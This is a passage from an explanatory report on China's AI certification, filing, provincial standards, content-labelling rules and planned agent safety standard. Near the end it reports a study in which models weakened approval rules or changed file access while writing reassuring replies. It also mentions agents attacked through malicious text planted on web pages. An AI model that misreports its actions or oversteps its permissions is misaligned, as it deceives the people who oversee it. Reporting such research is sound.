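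Filing is also easily mistaken for certification. In November 2025, a Mercedes-Benz assistant built on ByteDance's Skylark model completed filing in Beijing. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reported that the assistant had passed the review of "multiple national authorities" and that the city now had 163 filed models. The review was official, but filing only allows the service to open. CAC completes many such reviews, and its notice for September and October 2026 adds 133 services. The police ministry has warned that filing is no proof of safety, a warning 第一财经 also published. This applies even more strongly to a company that advertises its filing number as a mark of quality.

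Official approval may also help a large-model company list on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's STAR Market. In June 2026, the exchange issued guidelines for large-model companies that want to list there under rules for firms at an early commercial stage. *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) covers the condition that national authorities have approved a company's business or products. CAC's filing is the most likely to meet this condition. A certificate from an association or a testing institute is less likely to, because neither is a government authority.

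Awards and selection lists are even further from certification. Guangdong's industry department (2025) chose 50 AI devices, industry models and applications after companies applied, cities made recommendations and experts reviewed the entries. It asked local governments to promote the winners, which included an AI mouse and a robot for directing traffic. *《2025中国数智产业最具代表性AI大模型企业》榜正式发布* (datayuan, 2025) describes awards that a media group and a Shanghai industry alliance gave to the "most representative" large-model companies, with a jury that included the media group's core readers. Either kind of recognition may reflect real merit, but a customer cannot infer from it that anyone tested the model against a standard.

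The certificates that best fit the strict definition cover a large-model company's management rather than its models. For example, the China Quality Certification Centre (CQC) announced that it had given Alibaba Cloud an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (CQC, 2024).

### One set of rules for all certifiers

China also has voluntary certification schemes, such as the one for personal information handling, in which the state writes one set of rules that every participating certifier follows. In October 2026, SAMR published new measures, effective immediately, for managing these "nationally unified" schemes, 钛媒体 reported.

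By then there were 37 such schemes. They accounted for about 2.416 million valid certificates, or nearly 56% of all certificates in China, according to 每经网's *健全制度规则 规范质量认证市场秩序 市场监管总局发布新规* (2026). SAMR now manages the whole system. Other ministries propose schemes in their fields, are responsible for getting policies to use the certificates, and help supervise. Each scheme needs SAMR's approval and a number, and SAMR evaluates whether it works. The earlier draft also provided for technical committees and set requirements for certifiers and their staff, according to LexisNexis' *SAMR Seeks Comments on Administrative Measures for the Nationwide Unified Voluntary Certification* (2026).

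There is probably no unified certification scheme for large models yet. SAMR's announcement gives the number of schemes without listing them, and highlights low-carbon products, equipment manufacturing and services for daily life. One of the schemes could still cover AI, but SAMR would have had good reason to mention it, since AI standards were so prominent that year.

The measures make such a scheme easier to start because they include a pilot route for new technologies and business models, which could let certifiers try out a draft scheme before it applies nationwide. For example, CAC or MIIT could propose certification against GB/T 45654, and certifiers could use the pilot to find out how often a model needs retesting as it changes. The measures also encourage local governments to adopt policies that favour certificate holders. Certificates would remain voluntary, but subsidies and purchasing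 rules could give companies a strong reason to obtain one.

### Which test reports may carry the CMA mark

Buyers of tests often look for the CMA mark on the report. It means that the market regulator has licensed the laboratory for that kind of test. CNAS accreditation is separate and voluntary.

Since 1 June 2026, laboratories can obtain a CMA licence only for tests in a national catalogue, under SAMR's *市场监管总局关于对检验检测机构资质认定实施“一单一库”管理的公告* (2026). They may offer other tests if they are competent, the risks are controllable and the customer agrees, but they may not put the CMA mark on the reports. Existing licences for tests outside the catalogue lapse when the certificate expires. SAMR also told buyers not to require a CMA licence for these tests in tenders.

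If the catalogue, which anyone can search on CNCA's website, does not include a test of a chatbot's qualified rate, a laboratory that runs this test cannot properly put a CMA mark on the report, even if it has a valid licence to test firewalls. The lack of a mark then does not mean that the work was poor. SAMR can update the catalogue as standards change, and has created a "sandbox", a form of supervised trial, to help it add tests for emerging industries, and AI is an obvious candidate.

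Official testing services for AI already exist, but they do not necessarily issue certificates. In September 2026, the Shanghai Information Security Testing, Evaluation and Certification Center opened a public testing platform for AI companies, especially small ones. According to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), users receive a conclusion on a model's safety with suggestions for improvement, and a downloadable report on content labels. These are test results, although the organisation has "certification" in its name.

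The centre promises that the software judges forbidden outputs with at least 95% accuracy. The filing test's pass mark is 90%, so a 5% error rate can decide whether a model passes. If the software misjudged 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, a model with a true qualified rate of 94% would score 89.6% and fail. The platform is useful for finding faults before filing, but people would need to check the flagged answers before relying on the overall score.

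### Certificates without a proper audit

China has more than 1,190 certification bodies, which had issued over 4.32 million valid certificates to 1.15 million organisations by September 2026, according to 钛媒体. With so many competitors, a certifier can attract customers by being quick and lenient, because the customer pays the certifier and usually wants a pass. The people who later rely on the certificate rarely see the audit.

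SAMR's action plan for 2025 to 2030 acknowledges that weak public credibility is one of the certification industry's three major challenges, according to LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues the Action Plan for Enhancing Professional Competence in Quality Certification* (2025). The plan sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for getting certifiers and their staff to take proper responsibility for their work, making certification rules public, and making processes and results traceable.

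In 2025, Shanghai's market regulator randomly selected 10 certifiers and 215 companies, most of which held certificates. Inspectors looked for fake certification, the sale of certificates, work outside a certifier's licence, and audits with missing or shortened steps. They found problems at 48 certifiers, according to 上海市市场监督管理局 (2025). Only 10 certifiers were in the sample, so most of the cases were presumably found through the certifiers' customers. The regulator also wrote that most certifiers were able to follow the rules. The figure of 48 covers problems in general, so it does not show how many certifiers had sold certificates or skipped an audit.

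The licensing rules that SAMR published on 24 September 2026 address part of this. A certification body must now have a quality director, people responsible for each project's quality and a minimum number of auditors. A body that certifies products needs stronger testing capability of its own. The rules also specify when SAMR can cancel or revoke a licence. Existing bodies have six months to comply, according to 央广网's *市场监管总局发布《认证机构资质许可审查通则》* (2026), so the full effect will not appear before spring 2027.

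These requirements should make it harder for a certifier with hardly any staff to sell certificates without proper audits. Traceable records would also help inspectors check whether an auditor really visited a company. But a minimum number of auditors does not guarantee that any of them can judge a language model, and certifiers will still compete for the customers who choose and pay them. A unified scheme limits the effects of that competition by fixing what every certifier must check, which is a good reason to prefer one for large models over a collection of private schemes.

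The reforms also do little to control documents that only look like certification. An association can issue an "evaluation certificate", or a magazine can give an award, without a certifier's licence as long as it does not present the result as certification. Customers can look up certification bodies and the certificates they have issued in CNCA's public database. For everything else, customers have to ask the company for the full test report, including the model version, date, questions and score.

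## What the provinces do: Jiangsu, Guangdong and others

China probably has no unified certification scheme for large models, and some provinces and cities have begun to plan their own marks, ratings and rewards. Jiangsu has drafted a system of AI standards. Guangdong has concentrated on getting models through filing, and Fuzhou pays companies whose models get through. Local associations also write standards, some much less carefully than the national committees do.

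### Jiangsu's draft plan

Jiangsu is a manufacturing province north of Shanghai. Its market regulator, industry department and technical committee on AI standards set out their plan for AI standards in *江苏省人工智能标准体系建设指南（2025版）（征求意见稿）*, a draft for public comment. The province does not appear to have published a final version, so the plan's targets and list of standards are still proposals.

By 2027, Jiangsu wants its organisations to lead or join in writing at least 20 international, national, industry and local standards, and to produce 10 group standards and 20 company standards. It also wants standards to cover 85% of applications in key fields, and plans to train at least 30 model companies in using standards. The first target is modest because a standard counts even if a Jiangsu organisation only helped write it. More than 70 organisations helped draft the national test methods for large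 models, and one Jiangsu company among that many would be enough for a standard to count. The 85% target is hard to check because the draft does not define what it is a percentage of.

An annex lists 76 standards that Jiangsu still needs and considers urgent (the numbering runs to 77 but skips 8). The draft does not list AI standards that already exist or are being written, so it is difficult to see which entries a national standard already covers. Even if all 50 standards in Jiangsu's targets came from this list, they would cover about two-thirds of it.

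Each entry has one to three stars for urgency. An entry gets three stars if the products are mature and already compete on the market, two if they are in development or newly launched, and one if the work is still theoretical. Of the standards listed, 32 have three stars, 40 have two and 4 have one. The stars reflect commercial readiness rather than danger, so a standard for virtual presenters in online sales has three, while one on safety thresholds for testing self-driving cars on roads has two.

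### Comparison with the national plan

Jiangsu presents its system as a supplement to MIIT's 2024 guidelines and follows their outline closely. The system has eight modules, compared with seven parts in MIIT's guidelines, because Jiangsu separates products from services.

| Part of the national plan | Jiangsu's module | Main difference in Jiangsu | Urgent standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic general standards | A | A field for cooperation with neighbouring provinces | 5 |
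| Basic support | B | No field for system software | 4 |
| Key technologies | C | The same twelve fields in a different order | 4 |
| Intelligent products and services | D and E | Two modules instead of one part | 2 |
| New-style industrialisation | F | Sixteen local manufacturing clusters | 37 |
| Industry applications | G | No field for finance | 18 |
| Safety and governance | H | A field for quality and a Jiangsu trust mark | 6 |

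In Module F, Jiangsu adapts the national plan to its own economy. The module takes the steps of manufacturing from that plan, such as design and production, and adds the province's sixteen industrial clusters, including textiles, shipbuilding, semiconductors and food. The proposed urgent standards include ones for assessing algorithms that find defects in silicon wafers, controlling textile dyeing with AI, and monitoring the health of wind turbine blades. For most clusters, the draft proposes trials in local companies before the standards spread to the whole province.

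The two plans also divide AI into different layers. MIIT's layers are basic resources, software frameworks, models and applications, while Jiangsu's are basic resources, technology, applications and governance. Jiangsu leaves the software tools for building models almost entirely to national bodies, which makes sense for a province whose strength is in factories that use AI.

The draft also adds measures for the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Jiangsu, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Anhui. It gives top priority to a common way of coding AI data in the delta and to rules for sharing data between the delta's ports. It also proposes a "white list" for sharing data across provincial borders and a joint response to safety incidents.

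### Large models and testing in Jiangsu

Only one of the 76 entries is specifically about large models. It covers technical specifications and has three stars. The main text adds only that Jiangsu should write methods and metrics for training, evaluating and deploying large models to support its characteristic industries, and it sets no pass marks. The national series on large models already covers most of these topics, so a general Jiangsu standard would add little.

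Some of the narrower entries are more promising. One concerns whether a medical AI model still works at a new hospital. A model trained on one hospital's scans can do worse elsewhere because the machines and patients differ, and the national test methods do not cover this directly. Hospitals in one province could test the same model on their own records and compare the errors. Another entry would assess whether AI systems that assist with diagnosis are trustworthy.

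The draft calls for common testing methods, metrics based on real situations and a special assessment of data safety. It also calls for local universities and independent laboratories to improve their testing skills. The safety module covers encrypted storage, resistance to attacks and the repair of flaws until a system is retired. Self-driving and diagnostic systems should undergo an ethical risk assessment. The laws and standards listed as the draft's basis do not include the Interim Measures on generative AI or GB/T 45654, so a chatbot company could not use the draft as a guide to filing.

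The last entry in the annex, which has two stars, is a standard for "Jiangsu AI trusted certification" (江苏AI可信认证). The draft links it to a mark for systems that are robust, stable and traceable, but does not specify who would award the mark, what score a product would need or how long certification would last. The provincial committee could write the criteria, but a certifier would still need a national licence to certify products against them.

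Jiangsu's industry department has meanwhile organised a 2026 edition of its guidelines on AI security in manufacturing, which sort typical uses into entry, basic and advanced levels and offer solutions for each, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government. The guidelines help small factories choose suitable precautions and do not depend on the larger plan.

### Guangdong's filed models

Guangdong, the southern province that includes Guangzhou and Shenzhen, had 8 filed generative AI services in 2023 and 195 by September 2026, nearly a fifth of the national total, according to 羊城晚报's *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型“加速度”* (2026). By 4 December it had 266, the second-highest number in the country, according to 邹's *广东备案大模型数量达266款，位居全国第二* (2026).

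| Time in 2026 | Guangdong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| End of June to mid-July | 164 | 257 |
| September to October | 195 | 325 |
| 4 December | 266 | – |

The mid-year figures come from 黎 (2026), *稳居全国前列！广东已有164款备案大模型*, and 网信北京 (2026), *北京市新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*. Beijing's October figure comes from 千龙网 (2026), *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*. Guangdong and Beijing together had more than 40% of the 1,245 services on file nationally at the end of October. Guangdong's latest batch contained 35 models, about half of the increase of 71 since September. Either other models completed filing in between, or the province changed what it counts.

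The provincial cyberspace office holds public ceremonies for companies that have completed filing. At the fourth ceremony, in July 2026, 32 companies collected a "proof of filing" (备案证明) on stage. The document looks like a certificate but does not rank the model. The companies' products included three models for emotional companionship or mental health and several for schools. Officials also explained new national rules on AI that imitates human relationships, which took effect the next day.

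The provincial office therefore both reviews filings and promotes the companies that complete them. It has some reason to favour a high count of completed filings, which newspapers report alongside Guangdong's national rank. CAC's own review limits the damage if an office is too lenient.

### A common question bank

Guangdong's main contribution to testing is the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao Greater Bay Area joint laboratory for the safe development of generative AI, which opened in September 2025. It runs what 南方+'s *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026) calls China's first locally deployed system for testing the safety of generative AI, with about a million test questions. Companies use the system to assess themselves before filing, officials use it to check the filings, and inspectors use it for further checks after launch.

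A shared question bank could make companies' qualified rates comparable if the laboratory also marked all the answers in the same way. Small companies would also save the cost of writing 2,000 questions.

Companies could train their models on questions that officials later ask. The size of the bank gives some protection against this. If a company has practised on 10,000 questions and an official draws 1,000 at random from the full million, on average only about 10 of those would be familiar. The protection is weaker if the bank contains many variants of the same question, or if a company can use the system often enough to see most of the bank. The laboratory could avoid the problem by keeping a separate set for official checks.

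The laboratory has also built a framework that combines safety with a "quantified rating" of fairness, robustness and reliability. This appears to be the closest Guangdong has come to a provincial safety certificate, but filing does not require it. The plan for 2026 to 2028 adds assessing agents and applications, monitoring risks, and cooperating with Hong Kong and Macao on governance. The laboratory has opened service stations to give companies local help in Guangzhou and Shantou, and another for the cultural industries.

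### Approved lists and subsidies

Guangdong also has official lists of AI products. In April 2025, its industry department chose 50 winners: 13 devices, 8 industry models and 29 applications. The models include one for factory processes, one for medical laboratories, one for tourism and a cybersecurity model from the company Sangfor. This list is separate from the list of filed services, so a filed chatbot does not automatically become a recommended industry model.

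Most of Guangdong's AI funding goes to development rather than testing. Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024) aimed mainly to increase the province's computing power by 50% between 2025 and 2027. National manufacturing innovation centres in Guangdong can recover up to 40% of the cost of new research equipment, to a maximum of 50 million yuan (about US$7 million), according to Jiemian's *Guangdong offers subsidies of up to 50m yuan for AI, robotics innovation*. The provincial industry department (广东省工业和信息化厅, 2025) invited AI companies and research institutes to propose industrial large models for support in 2026. The provincial digital plan for 2025 also promised to support the filing of large models, along with their development and use, according to Southcn's *Launching the "Robot+" action*.

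Fuzhou, the capital of neighbouring Fujian, pays companies directly for filing their models. Under measures that run until the end of 2028, a company can receive up to 200,000 yuan (about US$28,000) for each model that completes filing with CAC and up to 100,000 yuan for each one registered with the provincial office, according to 新华网's *福州九举措 “力挺”人工智能产业* (2026). No company can receive more than 500,000 yuan a year.

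A company could reach that limit with two filed models and one registered application, or with five registered applications. Registration earns half as much as filing but takes much less work, so it may well be the easier way to earn the subsidy, and a company could be tempted to split one product into several. The city pays companies for completing the procedure, whatever the model's score. A subsidy for independent testing would improve safety more, especially if a company could claim it after a failed test and use the money to find the fault.

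Beijing and Shanghai offer services instead of rewarding companies merely for adding to the city's count of filed models. Beijing's cyberspace office answers questions about filing on a weekday telephone line, and Shanghai has its public testing platform.

### How local associations write standards

The Standardization Law allows provinces to issue local standards for special local needs, such as those arising from natural conditions and customs, but these seldom apply to chatbots. Group standards are easier to issue, because an association can write one on any subject in its field. Someone proposes a text, the association takes responsibility for it, and a draft goes out for comment before publication. The quality of the standard depends heavily on who takes part.

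Two drafts from 2026 show how little expertise this can involve. An association for metrology, standards, testing and certification in Xi'an prepared one of them, *生成式人工智能数据安全治理规范*, on data safety in generative AI. The draft lists only one drafting organisation, a support centre of the market regulator in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and one author.

The Xi'an draft covers much the same topics as GB/T 45654, including training data sources, output screening and record-keeping, but does not cite it. The draft requires companies to sort data into four levels of sensitivity and keep logs that let them trace an output to the user's input and the model version. Unlike the national standard, it sets no sample sizes or pass marks, so two auditors could assess the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

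The other draft, *人工智能大模型行业应用伦理治理指南*, comes from the Guangxi E-Commerce Enterprise Federation, a regional association of online traders. It is a discussion draft on the ethics of large models, dated January 2026, and the space for the drafters' names is still blank. It covers organisations throughout China and describes itself as an important part of the country's system for governing AI ethics. It also suggests that CAC, MIIT and other regulators use it as a reference in enforcement, though the federation has no power to give it such a role.

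Under Guangxi's draft standard, a company's ethics body should draw at least 30% of its members from outside, and high-risk uses need a new risk review every six months. People must also recheck all content in high-risk fields, including medical advice, which would be very hard to do. If a hospital's assistant gave 10,000 answers a day and each check took one minute, the hospital would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The draft also requires companies to get a licence or the regulator's approval before any high-risk use, although a voluntary standard cannot create a licensing duty.

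The final clause calls on medical institutions to share data between "smart hospitals", which has nothing to do with the rest of the text. The drafters very probably copied it from another standard. This is still a working draft, so the mistake may be corrected before publication. The federation also plans to run a one-year trial and revise the text based on experience, which is a sound idea if companies with large models take part.

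More specialised associations are arguably more useful. In September 2024, a big-data industry federation in Sichuan published *AI 大模型应用能力成熟度评价标准*, a standard for assessing how mature an organisation's use of large models is. It took effect that December, before the national test methods appeared. In Jiangsu, an association in Suzhou drafted a guide to grading AI companies in 2025. An association in Guangzhou's Baiyun district has drafted a standard for safe and trustworthy AI education platforms. A school that buys such a platform could therefore encounter the district association's standard, the joint laboratory's rating and the national rules.

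### Why provinces take part

Industrial policy explains most of this activity. A province that writes a test for AI in shipbuilding can shape it around the machines and data its own shipyards use. Local suppliers will then find the test easier to pass, and other shipyards may buy from them. Jiangsu is open about this aim in its draft and hopes that standards will help turn 30 technical results into products that industry can use.

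The same companies also get help with filing. The joint laboratory aims to reduce the cost of compliance and make the Greater Bay Area the best place in China to develop generative AI safely. A start-up that can choose where to set up may value saving a few months more than a subsidy of 200,000 yuan. This competition between provinces benefits companies as long as it is over the quality of advice, but it becomes harmful if provinces compete by checking less.

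Provinces also want to influence later national standards. Jiangsu plans to align its committee's work with that of the national committees and to help write their standards. A province that can offer a tested method and results from local factories has an advantage over one with only an idea. Sichuan's early standard shows that a local body can act before the national committees, but the date alone is not evidence that the national drafters used its work.

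### Duplication and the case for local trials

National bodies have also begun writing standards for single industries. In October 2026, SAMR published three guidance documents on AI in the steel industry, which classify its uses, set requirements for the datasets behind steel models and assess the maturity of services, according to 齐鲁壹点's *构建完整闭环！人工智能赋能钢铁行业首批标准发布* (2026). If national committees do the same for textiles or ships, Jiangsu's standards for those clusters may become redundant within a few years. Jiangsu plans to revise standards for key technologies every two years, which would give it a chance to withdraw them.

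Overlapping rules can also differ in substance. GB/T 45654 requires only a person's consent before their data is used for training, while the Xi'an draft would also require the provider to mask or anonymise the data first. A company can satisfy both by following the stricter rule, but this means extra work that the national drafters chose not to require. Chinese law does not fully prevent such differences, because it only forbids voluntary standards from falling below mandatory ones. The Guangxi draft gives way to new laws and mandatory standards, but not to GB/T 45654, which is a voluntary standard.

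The better argument for local work is that some questions need local evidence. Writing a good test for wafer defects requires wafers, and finding out how well a medical model works from one hospital to another requires several hospitals. A trial in one province also limits the harm a bad idea can do. The best of these trials could spread through the national pilot route for new certification schemes.

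That argument does not extend to general rules on data, ethics or harmful content. A chatbot serves users across the country, and a harmful answer does the same harm in Xi'an as in Nanjing. In these areas, provinces would do better to apply the national rules and send their results to the national drafters. Guangdong's question bank is a good example, because it helps check compliance with GB/T 45654 without adding new requirements.

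### Whether a pass counts in another province

A filing is valid throughout mainland China because the provincial office conducts only the first review and CAC completes the procedure. A company that files through Guangdong can therefore serve users in Jiangsu. Local offices decide on registrations, but CAC includes them in the national total and directs companies to the office where they are based, so a company very probably does not need to register the same application again elsewhere.

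Certificates from a licensed certification body are also valid nationwide because the licence is national, but provincial trust marks and associations' evaluations are not. A hospital in Anhui, for example, could accept a future Jiangsu mark, ask for another test or ignore the mark. The Jiangsu draft proposes a unified certification system across regions and an alliance in the Yangtze River Delta whose members would recognise one another's standards. Both are still only proposals, and for the alliance to work, its four members would have to agree on the tests and trust one another's laboratories.

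A filing carries over between provinces more easily than funding does. Guangdong limits its financial support for industrial models to organisations registered in the province, so a company from Zhejiang would have to set up a Guangdong subsidiary before it could apply.

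## Mandatory standards: content labels and AI agents

Most standards and marks that large-model companies encounter are formally voluntary, but labels for AI-generated content are mandatory. Since 1 September 2025, companies that generate or distribute such content have had to follow the labelling standard GB 45438-2025. TC260 is preparing a second mandatory standard, on the safety of AI agents, which regulators could use to decide which agents may go on the market.

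The labelling rules consist of two texts. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out who must label and check content. MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator also signed it. Article 11 requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, including GB 45438, the second text, which specifies what a label looks like. An expert commentary in 环球网 describes the two texts as a more detailed and technical version of the labelling principles in China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the legal term for media that algorithms generate or alter.

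### Visible labels

A provider must add a visible label where its service could confuse or mislead the public. Typical cases are synthetic voices, face swaps, image or video generators, and chatbots that imitate a person. A written label must combine "AI" or 人工智能 with a word for "generated" or "synthesised".

| Content | Form of the label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
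| Image | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side | Edge or corner |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short–long, short–short | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Video | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds | Edge or corner of the opening picture |
| Virtual scene | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side | Edge or corner of the opening picture |
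| Chat window | Words that stay on the screen | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the label's text must be at least 54 pixels tall. A ten-minute video needs this label only for its first two seconds, so cutting off the opening also removes the visible label.

Users may ask for a version without the visible label, for example to use in a film. The provider must first state in an agreement that the user is responsible for labelling, and must keep a record for at least six months. This exception does not cover the hidden label.

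### How a hidden label is built

Providers must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture or sound. The label is a short text string in a field whose name contains "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The table gives a hypothetical example in which company A generates a picture and a user then posts it on platform B.

| Part of the label | Meaning | After generation | After posting |
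|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is AI-generated | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | The generating service | Company A | Company A |
| ProduceID | That service's number for the picture | A-001 | A-001 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional protection by the generating service | A's signature | A's signature |
| ContentPropagator | The distributing service | Company A | Platform B |
| PropagateID | That service's number for the picture | A-001 | B-777 |
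| ReservedCode2 | Optional protection by the distributing service | Empty | B's signature |

In the first row, 1 means the content is AI-generated, 2 means it may be, and 3 means a platform suspects it is. A file may contain only one hidden label, which has room for the generating service and one distributor, so it does not record every site the file has passed through. TC260 added a guide to hidden labels in common image formats, including JPEG, PNG and WebP, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*.

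Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the original label. A digital watermark is part of the picture itself and can survive some kinds of copying, but while GB 45438 permits watermarks and CAC encourages them, neither requires them. A signature in one of the optional fields can expose a forged label, but it doesn't help if someone has deleted the whole label. CAC's rules forbid people to delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. The ban will deter ordinary companies more than fraudsters, who can run an open-weight model on their own computers and never add a label.

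### Who checks the labels

Platforms do most of the checking. When a user posts a file, the platform works through three cases:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform adds a notice that says so.
2. If the metadata has no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, the notice says that it may be AI-generated.
3. If neither applies but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

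The platform then writes its finding and its own details into the metadata. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, asks whether this burdens platforms too much, since they may have to add a visible notice where the generating service added only a hidden label. In the first case the burden seems light, because software can read the field automatically. The third case is harder because detection software makes mistakes, and neither text sets a minimum accuracy or gives photographers a way to appeal if a platform wrongly marks their work as suspect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises China's AI rules more generally for serving the state's control of content and offering individuals little recourse.

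App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content and, if so, check its labelling documents. Providers also submit these documents when they file an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment, so officials can find a missing label before launch.

### Compliance since September 2025

Large companies adapted quickly. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among those that had introduced labels or detection tools by early September. Zhipu's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to any text users copied.

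The first major enforcement action came in February 2026. CAC had platforms remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing labels, according to Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*. An AI-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), reports that many more accounts had been removed by May.

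In April, CAC also acted against companies that make the tools. It found that ByteDance's apps Jianying and Maoxiang and its website Jimeng AI had not labelled content effectively, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). CAC ordered the company to correct the faults and penalised those responsible, but gave no details. ByteDance has ample money and engineers, so its failure nearly eight months after the deadline suggests compliance was still patchy.

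Later totals are less specific. CAC dealt with 26,000 accounts in the first phase of its 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, but that phase also targeted unfiled models, poisoned training data and weak moderation, according to 证券时报's *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置*. During the same phase, Huawei's app store began checking AI apps specifically for filing and labels. In the second phase, CAC dealt with 49,000 accounts, mainly over false, violent or impersonating content, 新华网 reported in September 2026.

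Beijing's cyberspace office has published the largest figures. By September 2026, 68 major companies in the city used both kinds of label, and they had labelled 597 billion items at generation and more than 800 million during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). That is roughly 750 items labelled at generation for every one labelled during distribution. Most of that gap may be harmless, since people never post most of what a chatbot writes for them. But nobody has counted the unlabelled items, so the figures don't show how much AI content platforms are missing.

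To measure compliance, independent testers could take a few thousand AI-generated files, remove the metadata from half of them, post them all and count how many of each half the platforms label. Such evidence is scarce outside China too. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platforms under EU law, found little systematic, independent evidence on how platforms apply AI labels in practice.

### Why agents change the risk

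In May 2026, CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission defined an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. The law scholar Zhao Jingwu quotes this definition in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026).

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train ticket. The model proposes an action, such as searching a timetable. The software around the model checks that the agent is allowed to do this, runs the search and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step, and this repeats until the agent has paid for a ticket. An agent can pay the wrong person before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only after somebody reads it and acts on it.

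A model's replies can also misrepresent what it did. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may write a reassuring message while weakening an approval rule or changing who has access to a file. They tested nine models in 157 simulated office scenarios, most of which began with harmless edits and later introduced a risky request. They judged the files the models left behind, not the replies, and found an unsafe result in more than two-fifths of the cases. Changing the software around a model could also make its results better or worse.

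A filing test that scores only a model's raw output would miss most of this, because the danger depends on the whole product, including the agent's permissions and tools. Testers also have to check that an agent still completes harmless tasks, because an agent that did nothing would never leave a file in an unsafe state.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Zhao Jingwu notes that an attack may succeed because a user gave an agent too many permissions, or because a third party planted malicious text on a web page the agent read. He concludes that developers and service providers can no longer carry nearly all the duties, and that each party's share should depend on how much control it actually had.

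### The planned standard for agents

SAC (国家标准委) opened the project for *Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求), plan number 20263116-Q-252, in a notice dated 27 June 2026. The notice puts CAC in charge and entrusts the work to TC260. It lists the drafting organisations as the state-owned operator China Mobile, CESI, and CNCERT, the national centre that coordinates responses to network emergencies. The drafting organisations are also to produce an English version.

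人民邮电报's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) calls the planned standard the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. According to the article, it will cover agents offered to the public. A company that uses an agent only for its own staff would therefore probably be exempt, as it is under the filing rules. The article lists the main risks as leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention. The drafters aim to turn general safety rules into requirements that laboratories can test, and regulators are to use these requirements for supervision and market access.

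TC260 does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. Its working group on AI safety discussed the project at a meeting in Shanghai on 18 July. The drafters still have to finish a text, consult the public and put the standard through technical review before SAC can approve it. SAC allowed 18 months, which would end in late December 2027. GB 45438 took effect six months after publication. With a similar interval, the agent standard would become binding in mid-2028.

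TC260 published another draft in July, on how agents interact with one another and with external tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* covers both texts, which are easy to confuse.

A China Mobile proposal submitted to the IETF, the international body that develops internet standards, gives some idea of what the tests could involve. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out 55 metrics and combines static checks, tests of a running agent and simulated attacks. The proposal is separate from the mandatory standard, but China Mobile is listed first among the standard's drafters.

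A passing result may eventually become part of a filing procedure for agents. According to Zhao Jingwu, China's new five-year plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of agents. The mandatory standard would be an obvious basis for the assessment.

### Voluntary documents on agents

Companies that build agents already have several voluntary texts to work from.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
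|---|---|---|
| Interconnection series | How agents identify, find and call one another | Published June 2026 |
| MIIT industry standards | Classes of agent interface; safety of the Model Context Protocol | Planned in 2026 |
| TC260's guide to safety in AI applications | General rules for all sectors | Draft, January 2026 |
| TC260's six sector documents | Broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management, government | Moving to public comment in July 2026 |
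| Group standard T/SIA 065-2025 | Safety of agents' actions | In force since October 2025 |
| Guide by 新华网, CAICT and others | Five safety levels for assistant agents | Published June 2026 |

The interconnection series consists of guidance documents on overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, description, discovery, interaction and the use of tools (赵, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*). An AI travel agent could use such rules to find a hotel's booking agent, confirm its identity and send it a request in a form it can process. A common identity code would also help investigators trace a bad booking to the agent that made it. In November, CAICT's vice-president Ao Li told 科技日报 that links between different companies' agents were still at the trial stage. That month, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact that calls for, among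 other things, automatic cut-offs when an agent behaves abnormally.

MIIT's projects cover how agents connect to other software. DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reports that the ministry sought comments on planned standards for agent interfaces and for applications of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data.

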